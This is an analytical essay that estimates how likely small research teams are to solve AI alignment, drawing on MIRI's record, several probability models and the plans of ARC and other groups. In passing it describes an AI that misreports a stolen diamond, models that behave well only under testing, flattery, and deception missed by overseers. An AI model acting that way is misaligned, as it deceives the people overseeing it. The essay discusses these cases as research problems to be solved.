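MIRI's spending implies a similar number of researcher-years. It spent about $22.8 million from 2015 to 2020. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought $1.5 million a year would let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, or $250,000 to $375,000 per researcher per year. At that rate, $22.8 million pays for 61 to 91 researcher-years, compared with 68 from the staff numbers for the same six years.

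MIRI's staff spent some of that time raising money, training programmers and running recruitment workshops, including eight in 2019. If such work took a third of their time, about 50 researcher-years remain. But the count leaves out research associates such as Vanessa Kosoy, visitors to workshops, and whatever the agent foundations team did between 2021 and its departure in 2024. Adding a guess of 35 researcher-years for these to the full count gives about 110.

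The best single estimate is therefore about 75 researcher-years, with a range of 50 to 110. If the 2017 programme took half the research time from 2017 onwards, which is another guess, MIRI's leaders gave up on it after about 30 researcher-years.

### If nobody knows how hard the problem is

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate the odds for problems such as nuclear fusion or the Goldbach conjecture, where people can't guess the difficulty to the nearest factor of ten. He assumed that each problem stays unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold, at which point it is completely solved. The forecaster doesn't know where the threshold is, so the forecaster gives each doubling of total effort the same chance of reaching it (a log-uniform distribution).

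Let U be the most effort the problem could need. If a team has already spent effort e and failed, the chance that raising the total to k times e will succeed is

ln k / ln(U/e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an illustration, take 100 researcher-years of failure and a U of 100,000, which is two thousand people working for fifty years. Doubling the effort means k is 2, and the chance of success is 0.69 divided by 6.91, or 10%.

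That is too hopeful, because it assumes that 100,000 researcher-years would certainly be enough. Cotton-Barratt noted that some problems are impossible. To allow for this, we can imagine 1,000 problems that all look like alignment, 500 of which either have no solution or need more than 100,000 researcher-years. The other 500 need between 1 and 100,000 researcher-years, with 100 problems in each tenfold band (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on).

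The first 100 researcher-years cover two bands and solve 200 problems, a success rate of 20%. Of the 800 problems that remain, 500 are impossible or hopeless, which raises their share from 50% to about 63%. The next 100 researcher-years solve only about 30 more, or 4% of the 800. The odds have fallen by four-fifths, mostly because the second 100 researcher-years double the total effort only once, while the first 100 doubled it more than six times.

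With the counted effort in place of 100, the results are:

| Effort already spent | Chance it would have succeeded | Problem now out of reach | Chance for the next 100 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 60% | 5.7% |
| 75 | 19% | 62% | 4.5% |
| 110 | 20% | 63% | 3.5% |

The uncertainty about MIRI's staff time therefore matters little, and the choice of U doesn't matter much either. With 75 researcher-years spent, the chance of a solution in the next hundred researcher-years is 6.0% if U is 10,000 and 3.6% if U is 1,000,000. But if the forecaster starts by assuming that 90% of the problems are out of reach, instead of 50%, the chance drops from 4.5% to 0.8%.

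The out-of-reach share matters so much because this kind of model can hardly produce low odds without it. If a problem is known to be within reach, doubling the effort would have only a 1% chance of solving it if U were 2^100 times the effort already spent, which is more work than any civilisation could do. A related forum essay on comparing causes, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that the share of a problem solved by a given percentage increase in resources varies by only two or three orders of magnitude between problems.

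One reason to distrust the 4.5% is that the model gave MIRI a 19% chance at the outset, many times the starting range of 0.2% to 3%. The chance was that high because the model gave a tenth of all such problems a difficulty between 1 and 10 researcher-years. Almost nobody who had read the 2014 agenda, with its fourteen technical problems, would have expected a few people to finish within a year or two.

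The second reason is that the model adds the new team's work to MIRI's, but a new team can't continue research it has never seen. If it can't see the work from about 30 of MIRI's 75 researcher-years, it effectively starts at 45 and reaches 145. MIRI's failure still rules out every threshold below 75, so the new team's chance falls from 4.5% to 3.5%. A team that used none of MIRI's work would spend its first 75 researcher-years repeating it, and its chance would be 1.5%.

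Cotton-Barratt also warned against judging a whole problem by its parts. One sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty, so logical induction may barely have reduced the effort still needed.

### Counting failed years

A different method estimates the odds from the number of years without success, regardless of effort. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after n failed trials and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as a trial, the eight failed years from 2013 to 2020 imply a 10% chance of success in 2021 and a 53% chance by the end of 2030.

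Laplace's rule is awkward because its answer depends on the length of a trial. Before any work has happened, the rule gives a project a 50% chance of success in its first year if each trial lasts a year, but a 92% chance if each trial lasts a month.

A time-invariant version removes the problem by assuming that success can come at any moment, at some constant but unknown rate. After n failed years, the chance of success within the next m years is

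m / (n + m)

and it makes no difference whether one counts in years or days. For eight failed years and the next ten, the answer is 10/18, or 56%. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used Laplace's rule with an unknown rate to support a related formula for when AI researchers would have a clear path to general AI. Fallenstein was one of MIRI's three researchers the following year.

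The 56% is not credible, because the formula contains no information about alignment. It gives the same answer for any project that has failed for eight years, even an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. It also gives higher odds when the record of failure is shorter. Counting from 2003, when the institute turned to alignment, makes eighteen failed years and lowers the estimate to 36%. Replacing years with researcher-years doesn't help, because 100 more researcher-years after 75 failed ones gives 57%.

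The other rule starts with a 1 in 300 chance of success each year, Tom Davidson's best guess for ambitious research goals. After eight years without success, it gives about a 3% chance for the next ten.

Both rules use the same eight years of failure but assume different prior evidence. Davidson's rule works as if the forecaster had already seen 299 failed years. Eight more bring the total to 307, and the chance of success in the next ten years falls from 3.24% to 3.15%. The time-invariant rule assumes no earlier failures, so it uses only the eight real ones, which imply an average rate of one success every eight years.

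Eight years of failure are only weak evidence about which of those rates is right. Eight failures in a row happen about 34% of the time if the true chance of success is 1 in 8 a year, and about 97% of the time if it is 1 in 300. The failures therefore favour the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of less than three to one. A forecaster who began with even odds between the two rates would now put the chance of success within ten years at about 22%. One who began by giving the higher rate only a 1% chance would put it at 3.5%.

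Davidson knew that the choice of rule matters, so in the most sophisticated analysis in his report for Open Philanthropy, he assigned weights to several rules and then shifted weight towards those that best fitted the record of failure. A record as short as MIRI's would barely change the weights, so the answer would still depend mostly on the ones the forecaster chose at the start.

### Three causes of failure

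These rules are meant for people who know very little. In MIRI's case, a forecaster knows at least what Soares thought might have gone wrong with the 2017 programme: bad execution, a domain that is too difficult, or a flawed theory.

Each cause implies different odds for a new team. The following figures are invented. Let the new team's chance be 20% if MIRI merely carried out the research badly, 2% if the domain is too difficult, and 10% if the theory was flawed, since the new team could choose another. With equal weight on each cause, the estimate is

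(20% + 2% + 10%) / 3 = about 11%

With 70% on difficulty and 15% on each of the others, it is

0.15 × 20% + 0.70 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% = about 6%

So even someone who mostly blames the difficulty of the problem gets more than half of their estimate from the 15% chance that MIRI did the work badly. For a lower estimate, a pessimist would have to be very sure that MIRI did the work well.

The 20% is more doubtful than the weights, because it implies that a team could produce a complete theory of alignment one time in five just by working well. That is nearly seven times the top of the starting range. Dividing all three figures by ten brings them into line with that range and lowers the two estimates to about 1.1% and 0.6%.

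The figure for a flawed theory depends on the new team choosing a different theory. If the team uses the same theory as MIRI and cannot succeed when that theory is wrong, the original estimates of 11% and 6% fall to about 7% and 4%.

Events after 2020 are weak evidence about why MIRI's 2017 programme failed. Some of its researchers stayed to rescue the programme, and by 2024 the institute had announced no success. If the problem was bad execution, the rescue had a fair chance of succeeding, say 30%. If the domain was too hard or the theory was wrong, the chance was perhaps 1% or 2%. If the three explanations start with equal weights, the failed rescue lowers the probability of bad execution from 33% to 26% and the overall estimate from 11% to about 10%. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had published how many people tried and for how long.

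Several causes may also have contributed at once. If a team does poor work on a hard problem and its theory is also mistaken, better execution alone would not have led it to a solution.

### What the failure shows about the problem

Yudkowsky and Soares came to explain MIRI's record mostly by the difficulty of the problem. Soares was undecided in 2020, but he and Yudkowsky later recommended leaving alignment to people with enhanced intelligence, which makes little sense if better management would have been enough. When Yudkowsky called alignment "lethally difficult" in *AGI Ruin*, he meant that, with existing techniques, nobody was on course to build a powerful system that could be trusted not to kill literally everyone. He was not referring to the difficulty of reaching perfection or mathematical proof.

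Most of his argument concerns features of the problem itself, such as the lack of second chances, and doesn't depend on MIRI's record. But he also appealed to his long experience working on alignment, and the strength of that appeal depends on how much one can learn from a failure.

Paul Christiano thought one could learn very little from MIRI's record. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that Yudkowsky seemed confident about the difficulty of alignment "based largely on his own experiences working on the ...". Christiano objected that society as a whole had spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail to solve, or even make significant progress on, the large majority of problems that established research fields solve routinely. For example, MIRI had looked for a coherent formula for corrigibility and not found one, which he called "not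 much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable.

In his view, people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. He thought it might well be very hard, and that humanity might well fail even if it is easy.

The dispute is over how likely MIRI was to solve a problem of ordinary difficulty. Two people might both start with even odds that alignment is ordinary or very hard, and both give MIRI a 2% chance of solving it if it is very hard. If one thinks MIRI had an 80% chance of solving an ordinary problem, its failure should make that person 83% sure that alignment is very hard. If the other puts that chance at 5%, the failure should raise their estimate only from 50% to 51%.

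Christiano's argument is less encouraging for small teams than it may sound. In the same example, the person who admired MIRI gives a new team just like it about a 15% chance, while the person who did not gives it under 4%. The admirer is much more pessimistic about the problem but still expects more from the next attempt. If MIRI's failure is weak evidence about alignment because the team was weak, that is encouraging only for a stronger team or a whole research field.

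Discounting MIRI's effort for quality has the same effect. Open Philanthropy's advisors compared five of its best recent results with one to three years of work by an unsupervised graduate student. MIRI had put in about seven researcher-years over the period that the results came from. At that rate, its 75 researcher-years were worth something like 20 of the student's. In Cotton-Barratt's model, replacing 75 with 20 raises the chance for the next 100 good researcher-years from 4.5% to 9%. But if the next team's hundred are worth only as much as MIRI's were, the chance is back to about 4%. (The five results were also only part of MIRI's output, so the discount is probably too steep.)

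Christiano also objected that Yudkowsky moved too quickly from the failure of one technique to pessimism about all research on it. Future researchers can choose how to carry out an idea, so ruling it out requires showing that none of their choices would work. A commenter on Christiano's reply had privately written down objections to *AGI Ruin* before reading Christiano's. One was that Yudkowsky blurred the difference between an approach that doesn't obviously solve alignment and one that is doomed.

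This is a good argument against treating the failure of the 2017 programme as proof that nobody can replace gradient descent with something easier to understand. It is weaker against the claim that such a replacement is unlikely, which is what a forecaster cares about. People who believed in the idea spent thirty researcher-years on it and failed, and that should lower the odds somewhat, even if thousands of versions remain untried.

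Christiano also conceded that researchers in other fields mostly pick problems that look just within reach, while people chose alignment because it is important, and nobody made sure it was soluble. This is a reason to prefer the lower part of the starting range.

Christiano questioned how far to trust Yudkowsky's judgment of difficulty, arguing that Yudkowsky had no special expertise in how research progresses. He cited two of Yudkowsky's predictions: that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, which they found in 2012, and that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. The second prediction suggests that Yudkowsky used to overestimate what small groups can do.

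People were still arguing about Yudkowsky's and Christiano's records in 2026. In comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), one person said that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky had predicted the course of AI quite precisely. Another replied that Christiano was ahead, but not by a huge margin, and recalled that Christiano had apparently lost a bet with Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Predicting how fast AI improves is a different skill from judging whether a theory of alignment is within reach, and no one has a scored record on the second.

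A third group blames the approach. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors had the intuition that safety research is most promising when done close to the work that makes AI more capable. If they are right, MIRI failed because it put theory first, and better theorists would have failed too. The odds for small theoretical teams are then as poor as if the domain were too difficult, though alignment might still be quite manageable for others.

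MIRI's leaders resisted that conclusion. In its 2020 statement, MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about its own research but no less pessimistic about the alternatives. This is consistent if the whole problem is very hard. But Soares and Yudkowsky had used the same judgment to pick the 2017 programme and to reject other people's ideas, so when the programme largely failed, they had some reason to be less sure of the rejections too.

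None of this settles the weights. The case for difficulty rests mainly on arguments about the problem, and the record adds only a little to them. MIRI's failure shouldn't do much to change the mind of a forecaster who finds those arguments unpersuasive, and a forecaster who is persuaded by them already has enough reason to think the problem is hard.

### Why MIRI's projects were not separate trials

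MIRI ran at least three programmes: agent foundations, the 2017 programme, and an agenda on machine-learning systems that it announced in 2016. Counting these as three failed attempts at alignment would be too simple.

The machine-learning agenda hardly counts as an attempt, because its researchers left for other projects in 2017, on good terms, after little more than a year. The other two programmes came from the same people. At the start of 2015, MIRI's whole research team was Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares, and those three later supplied the ideas for the 2017 programme. For agent foundations, MIRI had also required new recruits to be an "extremely close fit" in research taste. It relaxed the requirement when it started hiring engineers, but still wanted people who were fairly close. Anyone likely to think that the leaders' research direction was wrong would have had trouble getting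 hired.

Shared assumptions change what several failures mean. For example, if three independent projects each have a 15% chance of success, all three fail 61% of the time. Suppose instead that all three rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being right, and that each project succeeds 75% of the time if the assumption is right and never if it is wrong. Each project still has a 15% chance of success, but all three fail 80% of the time.

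After the first failure, the chance that the assumption is right falls from 20% to about 6%, and after the third it is 0.4%. The three failures are therefore strong evidence that a team sharing the assumption will fail, but they are not evidence about a team that rejects it. Treating them as three independent trials with the same chance of success for every team would overestimate the odds for MIRI's imitators and underestimate them for everyone else.

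Statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations a set of related ones is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of observations and ρ is the correlation between them, which runs from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. In the illustration ρ is about 0.7, so the three projects provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

The subproblems within agent foundations were also linked. MIRI had seen no major advance since about 2012 on how a system can trust a smarter successor, and it planned to give the question less attention in 2016. Then logical induction, which Garrabrant had developed for a different problem, turned out to solve several of the outstanding puzzles. The following year, MIRI predicted progress of 1 out of 5 in the area that included this question, but rated the actual progress 4.

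These links make successes cluster. When one missing idea holds up five problems, a team may look stuck on all five for years and then solve several at once. In that case, the five stalled problems are closer to one failure than to five. For the same reason, a forecaster shouldn't count logical induction and the results that followed from it as separate signs of promise.

MIRI's researchers pursued several approaches, though. The institute had few layers of management, and MIRI wrote that its mathematical research in particular followed each person's own view of the problem and that it did not expect everyone to agree. In 2019 Abram Demski moved away from traditional decision theory towards learning theory, which Kosoy already favoured. Evan Hubinger worked on problems in a training method that Christiano had proposed, an approach that MIRI's leaders doubted. Overall, MIRI's record probably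 counts as between one and two independent attempts.

The yearly trials in Laplace's rule are even less independent. In 2019 Soares and his colleagues were mostly continuing work they had started in 2017, so if the idea behind it was wrong, the second and third years had no real chance of success. The eight failed years include perhaps two or three real changes of direction.

### The estimate after the record

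A forecaster can update the starting range of 0.2% to 3% by keeping Cotton-Barratt's model but lowering the share of problems within reach until a team's first 100 researcher-years have odds in that range. The update then depends on how much lower the odds are for the next 100 researcher-years.

If the problem could take as little as one researcher-year, the next hundred researcher-years have about a fifth of the first hundred's chance of solving it. A minimum of 20 researcher-years seems more realistic for a foundational problem this broad, and it gives the next hundred about half the chance of the first. Davidson's rule would leave the odds almost unchanged. Halving the odds is a reasonable compromise. It gives a 0.1% to 1.5% chance of success to a team that resembles MIRI, can read its published work and spends another 100 researcher-years on a similar approach. With the same allowance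 as before for deadlines and adoption, the chance of a theory that arrives in time and gets used is about 0.01% to 0.5%.

After eight years of work and about $25 million, the estimate falls only by half, because a forecaster who started at 1% already expected MIRI to fail 99 times out of 100. The highest starting estimate is fifteen times the lowest, so two people who still disagree about the odds after reading the record probably disagree about the base rate.

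## Adjusting the estimate for a different team

The range of 0.1% to 1.5% is for a team much like MIRI that spends another 100 researcher-years on a similar approach. Other teams may differ from MIRI in at least six ways that affect the odds.

| Difference from MIRI | Effect on the odds | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A method that rejects MIRI's assumptions | Up to twice as high | Moderate, since it only undoes the update from MIRI's failure |
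| Feedback from results that outsiders can score | Higher | Weak, because the scores may measure the easy part |
| Openness | Probably higher | Weak, mostly the opinions of people who worked at MIRI |
| More researchers | Higher, but less than in proportion | Moderate for total effort, unsettled for team size as such |
| Less time before dangerous AI | Lower | Strong on the direction, but nobody knows the date |
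| Better AI tools | Higher by an unknown amount | Strong for proofs, weak for concepts |

For a team whose approach is truly different from MIRI's, the estimate can at most return to the starting range of 0.2% to 3%. Going above 3% requires evidence that the new approach is good, and MIRI's failure isn't evidence of that.

Extra effort brings diminishing returns in the log-uniform model. Thirty people working for ten years would add 300 researcher-years to MIRI's 75. That is three times the 100 researcher-years in the estimate, but the team's odds of success would be only 1.9 times as high.

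### The Alignment Research Center

The clearest forecast from another small team comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, which Paul Christiano leads. In June 2023, according to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* (2023), its theory team had three permanent members and up to three temporary ones. The team wanted a way to train AI systems to report honestly what they believe. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief steals it after tampering with the cameras. If the trainers reward answers that look right to them, the AI may learn to describe what the cameras show and never mention that the diamond is gone.

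Michael Winer (2026), a researcher at ARC, described ARC's current plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC wants to calculate how often an AI model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until that rate is acceptably low. Ordinary testing can't measure the rate if catastrophes are very rare, or if the model behaves well only during tests. ARC therefore wants to calculate it from the numbers inside the neural network, without assuming that the model's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour.

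Winer illustrated this rule with prime factors. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 of them and find that 600 do. A pollster would estimate 60%. An estimator of ARC's kind starts with a reason to expect half and applies the results only to the 1,000 numbers checked, so its estimate rises from 50% to about 50.00001%.

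The plan has five parts, and Winer was frank about how far along each one was.

| Part of the plan | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimate a network's behaviour from its internal numbers | Beats sampling, on average, for a simple type of network with random numbers inside |
| Find the structure that training adds, and use it to improve the estimate | ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example |
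| Deal with real-world data | A list of well-defined questions, but very little work on them |
| Define the behaviour to aim for | The most neglected part, with tests years away |
| Detect good results that come about for the wrong reasons (optional) | Nobody has a precise conjecture |

The part that works best concerns networks that haven't learned anything, but a dangerous AI would contain a lot of learned structure. Winer wrote that continued failure to find good toy examples of such structure would be "a huge red flag".

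*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The goals are to find explanations of a trained model's behaviour automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to make good enough predictions. If the three goals were independent and equally likely, a 10% chance of achieving them all would imply about a 46% chance for each. Christiano thinks such explanations very likely exist, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

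This forecast is good by the standards that MIRI's early forecasts mostly failed. It has a speaker, a defined event, a number and a deadline, though the deadline isn't a calendar date. Christiano also said that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within six to twelve months. Suppose that probability is 50%. Of 100 teams in ARC's position, 10 would succeed and 90 would fail, and 45 of the failures would find out within the year. A team still confident after a year would then have an 18% chance of success (10 in 55). If ARC drops the plan, outsiders will find out much sooner than they did with MIRI's 2017 programme.

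The three goals leave out what behaviour to aim for, so the 10% is not the chance of a sufficient theory. Christiano thought that success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but he expected a few years of ARC's work to cut that risk by only a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If success would halve the risk, a cut of that size means that ARC's work adds at most about four percentage points to the chance of success, and the rest of the 10% does not depend on it.

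David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, was much less hopeful and had become very sceptical by the time he left. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argued that a method for explaining networks must accept some facts without explanation, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". But such a method might also accept "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" without explanation, and so could miss deception.

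Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's answer had changed. It now expects to explain everything that happens inside a pure computation, including how much losing its queen hurts a chess program's chances. Brute facts, which the method leaves unexplained, can come only from data about the outside world. The method should prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack", to the model's good behaviour, which is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano conceded that this makes the plan look much more ambitious, but he thought it would help ARC succeed or fail faster. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the details.

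A critical forum post, *ARC's research agenda* (2026), reports that Matolcsi put the full plan's chances close to zero and that ARC's own researchers usually said 10% to 20%. This is weak evidence, because the post is second-hand and LessWrong rejected it under its rule against AI-assisted writing. We should also expect some disagreement of this kind, since hopeful people are more likely to join a project and stay.

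One way to use Christiano's forecast is to average it with an outside-view figure of 1%, which gives 5.5%. If achieving ARC's goals would produce a sufficient theory half the time, which is a guess, the chance of a sufficient theory is a little under 3%. That is close to the top of the starting range, so giving this much weight to the forecast of ARC's leader doesn't require abandoning the range.

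ARC gets better feedback than MIRI's 2017 programme did. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers the public prizes totalling at least $100,000 for beating ARC's estimates for random networks, and anyone can check who wins. ARC also recommended Matolcsi's criticisms to readers of its website. Jacob Hilton, its vice-president of research, was similarly candid about a separate challenge, calling the progress on it "fairly marginal" and saying that researchers were not much closer to meeting it.

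Another ARC researcher wrote on the group's blog that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since 2022. That may be true, but it resembles Soares's reports that he felt less confused each week, and a forecaster should give more weight to the contest. In 2023 Christiano called designing these estimators ARC's "key technical risk", and three years later ARC could build them only for networks without learned structure.

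### Wentworth and Kosoy

The researcher John Wentworth publishes a report on his plan around the end of each year, so his progress is unusually easy to follow. He plans to understand abstraction well enough to read the concepts inside an AI, choose one that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI towards it.

He explains abstraction with a box of gas. The molecules collide so often that any small uncertainty about their positions soon makes their individual paths unpredictable. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to describe the gas with those quantities, so the abstraction is natural. If the concepts people care about are natural too, an AI should have them, and people might be able to find them inside it.

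In 2023 and 2024 Wentworth mainly worked on "natural latents", a mathematical test for whether a summary contains all the information that distant parts of a system share. The test can show that energy belongs in the description of a gas, but it doesn't supply the gas laws, which relate energy, volume and other quantities. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he wrote that the work needed another foothold and added, "We don't know yet what that next foothold will look like." He gave no probability of finding one.

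One commenter thought that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human mind, and so not be natural for an AI. The commenter also found Wentworth's progress slow given how close he had seemed to think he was, and accused him of jumping to a general theory from a few examples. The commenter had not followed the details since summer 2024, but Wentworth's own account also supports a cautious estimate, since he has formal results on part of the problem and is still looking for the idea that would take him further.

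Vanessa Kosoy's work is closer to MIRI's, and MIRI has helped fund it. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents that would let people prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes one candidate method, Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to learn its user's values and act on them. Kosoy called it "hypothesized".

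Kosoy's group consisted of her and Alex Appel, and spent about $400,000 in a year. Kosoy wrote in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that she wanted to hire a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing. She named three ways the hire could fail: she might not find a suitable person, the person might not be skilled enough, or the chosen direction might not work. She didn't say how likely any of these was.

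Two people working for ten years would add 20 researcher-years to MIRI's 75. That gives about 28% of the chance that another 100 researcher-years would, so the range for a MIRI-like approach falls to between 0.03% and 0.4%. These figures may be too low if Kosoy's approach differs enough from MIRI's, but they still show how much a very small team's size lowers its odds, however good its ideas are.

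The wider field of agent foundations is small too. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a five-day conference in Pittsburgh for about 35 people. If 35 researchers all worked full time for ten years and built on MIRI's results, their chance under the model would be about twice that of a team that spent 100 researcher-years. They don't share a research programme, though, so adding up their years probably overstates what they can do together.

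### Funding sixty projects

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried a broader model. *The Alignment Project* reports that the institute's fund awarded over £27 million in its first round, more than MIRI spent in eight years. The money went to more than 60 projects in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government said in February 2026 that the projects came from eight countries and that a second round was due to open (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The institute has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

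The fund doesn't require anyone to produce an alignment theory. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Many projects could succeed at parts of this without making progress toward a sufficient theory. The average grant of about £450,000 would pay a handful of researchers for a year or so.

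Funding many groups keeps one mistaken idea from ruining all of them, as long as the groups really think differently. Christiano warned that much current alignment research could fail together. If capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the training, every attempt to shape what they learn would fail for the same reason. By the formula for correlated observations, 60 projects with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 3.2 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.05, about 15.

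Winer's account of ARC's plan suggests that designing estimators suits this model. He called that work "extremely parallelizable", because academics can each take a type of system they already understand. The questions about real-world data currently require too much background to hand out. Deciding what behaviour to aim for requires knowing both ARC's methods and the wider field, and very few people do. A fund like the Alignment Project therefore looks good at buying formal results, but someone still has to combine them into a theory.

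### How much AI assistance adds

AI tools could change these figures more than anything else. Hilton forecast that AI would plausibly become superhuman at mathematics in the late 2020s or early 2030s. About a year later, he wrote that he had probably underestimated the pace. ARC's researchers already rely heavily on AI, and in 2026 ARC was looking for someone to automate as much of its work as possible.

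On the optimistic view, cheap proof search simply multiplies researcher-years. Take the log-uniform model with 100 researcher-years already spent and a limit of 100,000, and assume that the problem is within reach. Raising total effort tenfold then gives a chance of success of

ln 10 / ln 1,000 = 33%

Doubling it gives only 10%. The 33% assumes that AI effort counts as much as human effort, and would fall to about 12.5% if half of such problems were out of reach to begin with. To reach 33%, a new team that contributes 100 researcher-years would need AI to make each of them worth nine.

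The opposing view is that researchers mostly lack the right definitions, and they can't prove a claim until they can state it precisely. Winer admitted that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", the central word in its plan. MIRI's experience also supports this view. If Soares was right about which part of the work leading to logical induction was hard, a machine that found one of the proofs instantly would have saved MIRI less than a week.

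Christiano and Wentworth both expect people to remain the bottleneck. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and people may struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them. Wentworth plans to hand some work to AI if time is short, but thinks someone will still have to understand the subject well enough to tell real progress from slop.

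The way developers train AI could make this worse. Caspar Oesterheld leads a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to improve AI systems' reasoning about "conceptual" questions, which have no clear way to check the answer. The research training programme MATS says in *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* that standard training probably won't improve this reasoning much and might even harm it, for example by teaching models to flatter their users.

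Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment research provides little evidence about alignment theory, however well its AI researchers did, because it concerned ways to reduce known failures, such as deception, for which public benchmarks already exist. Anthropic chose this kind of work partly because success is measurable. It contrasted this work with tasks that are hard to supervise, including getting an AI to reveal what it knows, which is the problem ARC set out to solve. On such tasks, people checking an AI researcher's work can miss its mistakes.

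Still, working on proofs can help researchers find better definitions. A team that can test a definition's consequences in a day instead of a month will throw out bad definitions faster. ARC rejects any method if it can think of a plausible way the method could fail, and AI could help find those failures. Winer also wrote that ARC still learns something new and important each time it builds an estimator for another type of system. If AI makes estimators easier to build, it may give researchers better concepts too.

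Suppose, as a compromise, that half of a project's time is spent on definitions, which AI doesn't speed up, and that AI does the other half nine times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/9, or 56%, of the original time, so each researcher-year is worth about 1.8 without AI. The table applies this to a team of ten, again assuming that 100 researcher-years have already been spent and that the problem is within reach. It also covers the case where the team has only three years, because the AI progress that helps the researchers may also bring dangerous AI sooner.

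| AI assistance | Chance of success in ten years | Chance of success in three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% |
| Speeds up proofs only | 15% | 6% |
| Speeds up everything ninefold | 33% | 19% |

If AI speeds up only the proofs, a team with three years and AI does worse than one with ten years and no AI. Even instant proofs would raise the ten-year figure only to 16%, because half the work would still take as long as before. If AI speeds up everything, the three-year team does better.

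For now, the "proofs only" row seems closer to the truth for alignment theory. ARC has made the most progress on the parts of its plan that have precise questions, and several of the remaining parts don't have them yet. But Hilton's forecast shows that people in the field have already underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and they could make the same mistake about its progress on concepts.

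### A worked transfer

A hypothetical new team has ten researchers who reject MIRI's main assumptions, publish their work, have good AI tools and expect dangerous AI in five years. A forecaster can estimate the team's odds in four steps.

1. *Choose the range.* The approach is new, so start with 0.2% to 3% for 100 researcher-years. For a team close to MIRI's approach, start with 0.1% to 1.5%.
2. *Count the effort before the deadline.* Ten people working for five years put in 50 researcher-years. If AI speeds up only the proofs, these are worth 90. With a minimum difficulty of 20 researcher-years, as before, 90 gives about 93% of the chance that 100 would, or 0.19% to 2.8%.
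3. *Consider feedback and openness together.* They overlap, because a team that publishes nothing gets few outside opinions. Raising the estimate by up to half for both seems reasonable, but only if outsiders can score results on the central problem. If they can score only the easier parts, leave it unchanged.
4. *Multiply by the chance that developers use the theory.* The earlier allowance of 10% to 30% covered both timeliness and use. This estimate counts only work done before the deadline, so applying the full allowance would penalise the team twice for lack of time. If developers would use a timely theory half the time, the chance of one that is both in time and in use is about 0.1% to 1.4%.

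Without AI, step 2 would give 0.11% to 1.7%. Counting AI work in full would raise that to about 0.4% to 6%. In this example, AI that speeds up only the proofs roughly makes up for having five years instead of ten.

If the team has published its own forecast, the forecaster should check which event it covers before combining it with these figures. A forecast like Christiano's already includes the deadline, so the forecaster shouldn't reduce it again for the chance that the team finishes too late, but should reduce it if the team's goals leave out any part of a sufficient theory.
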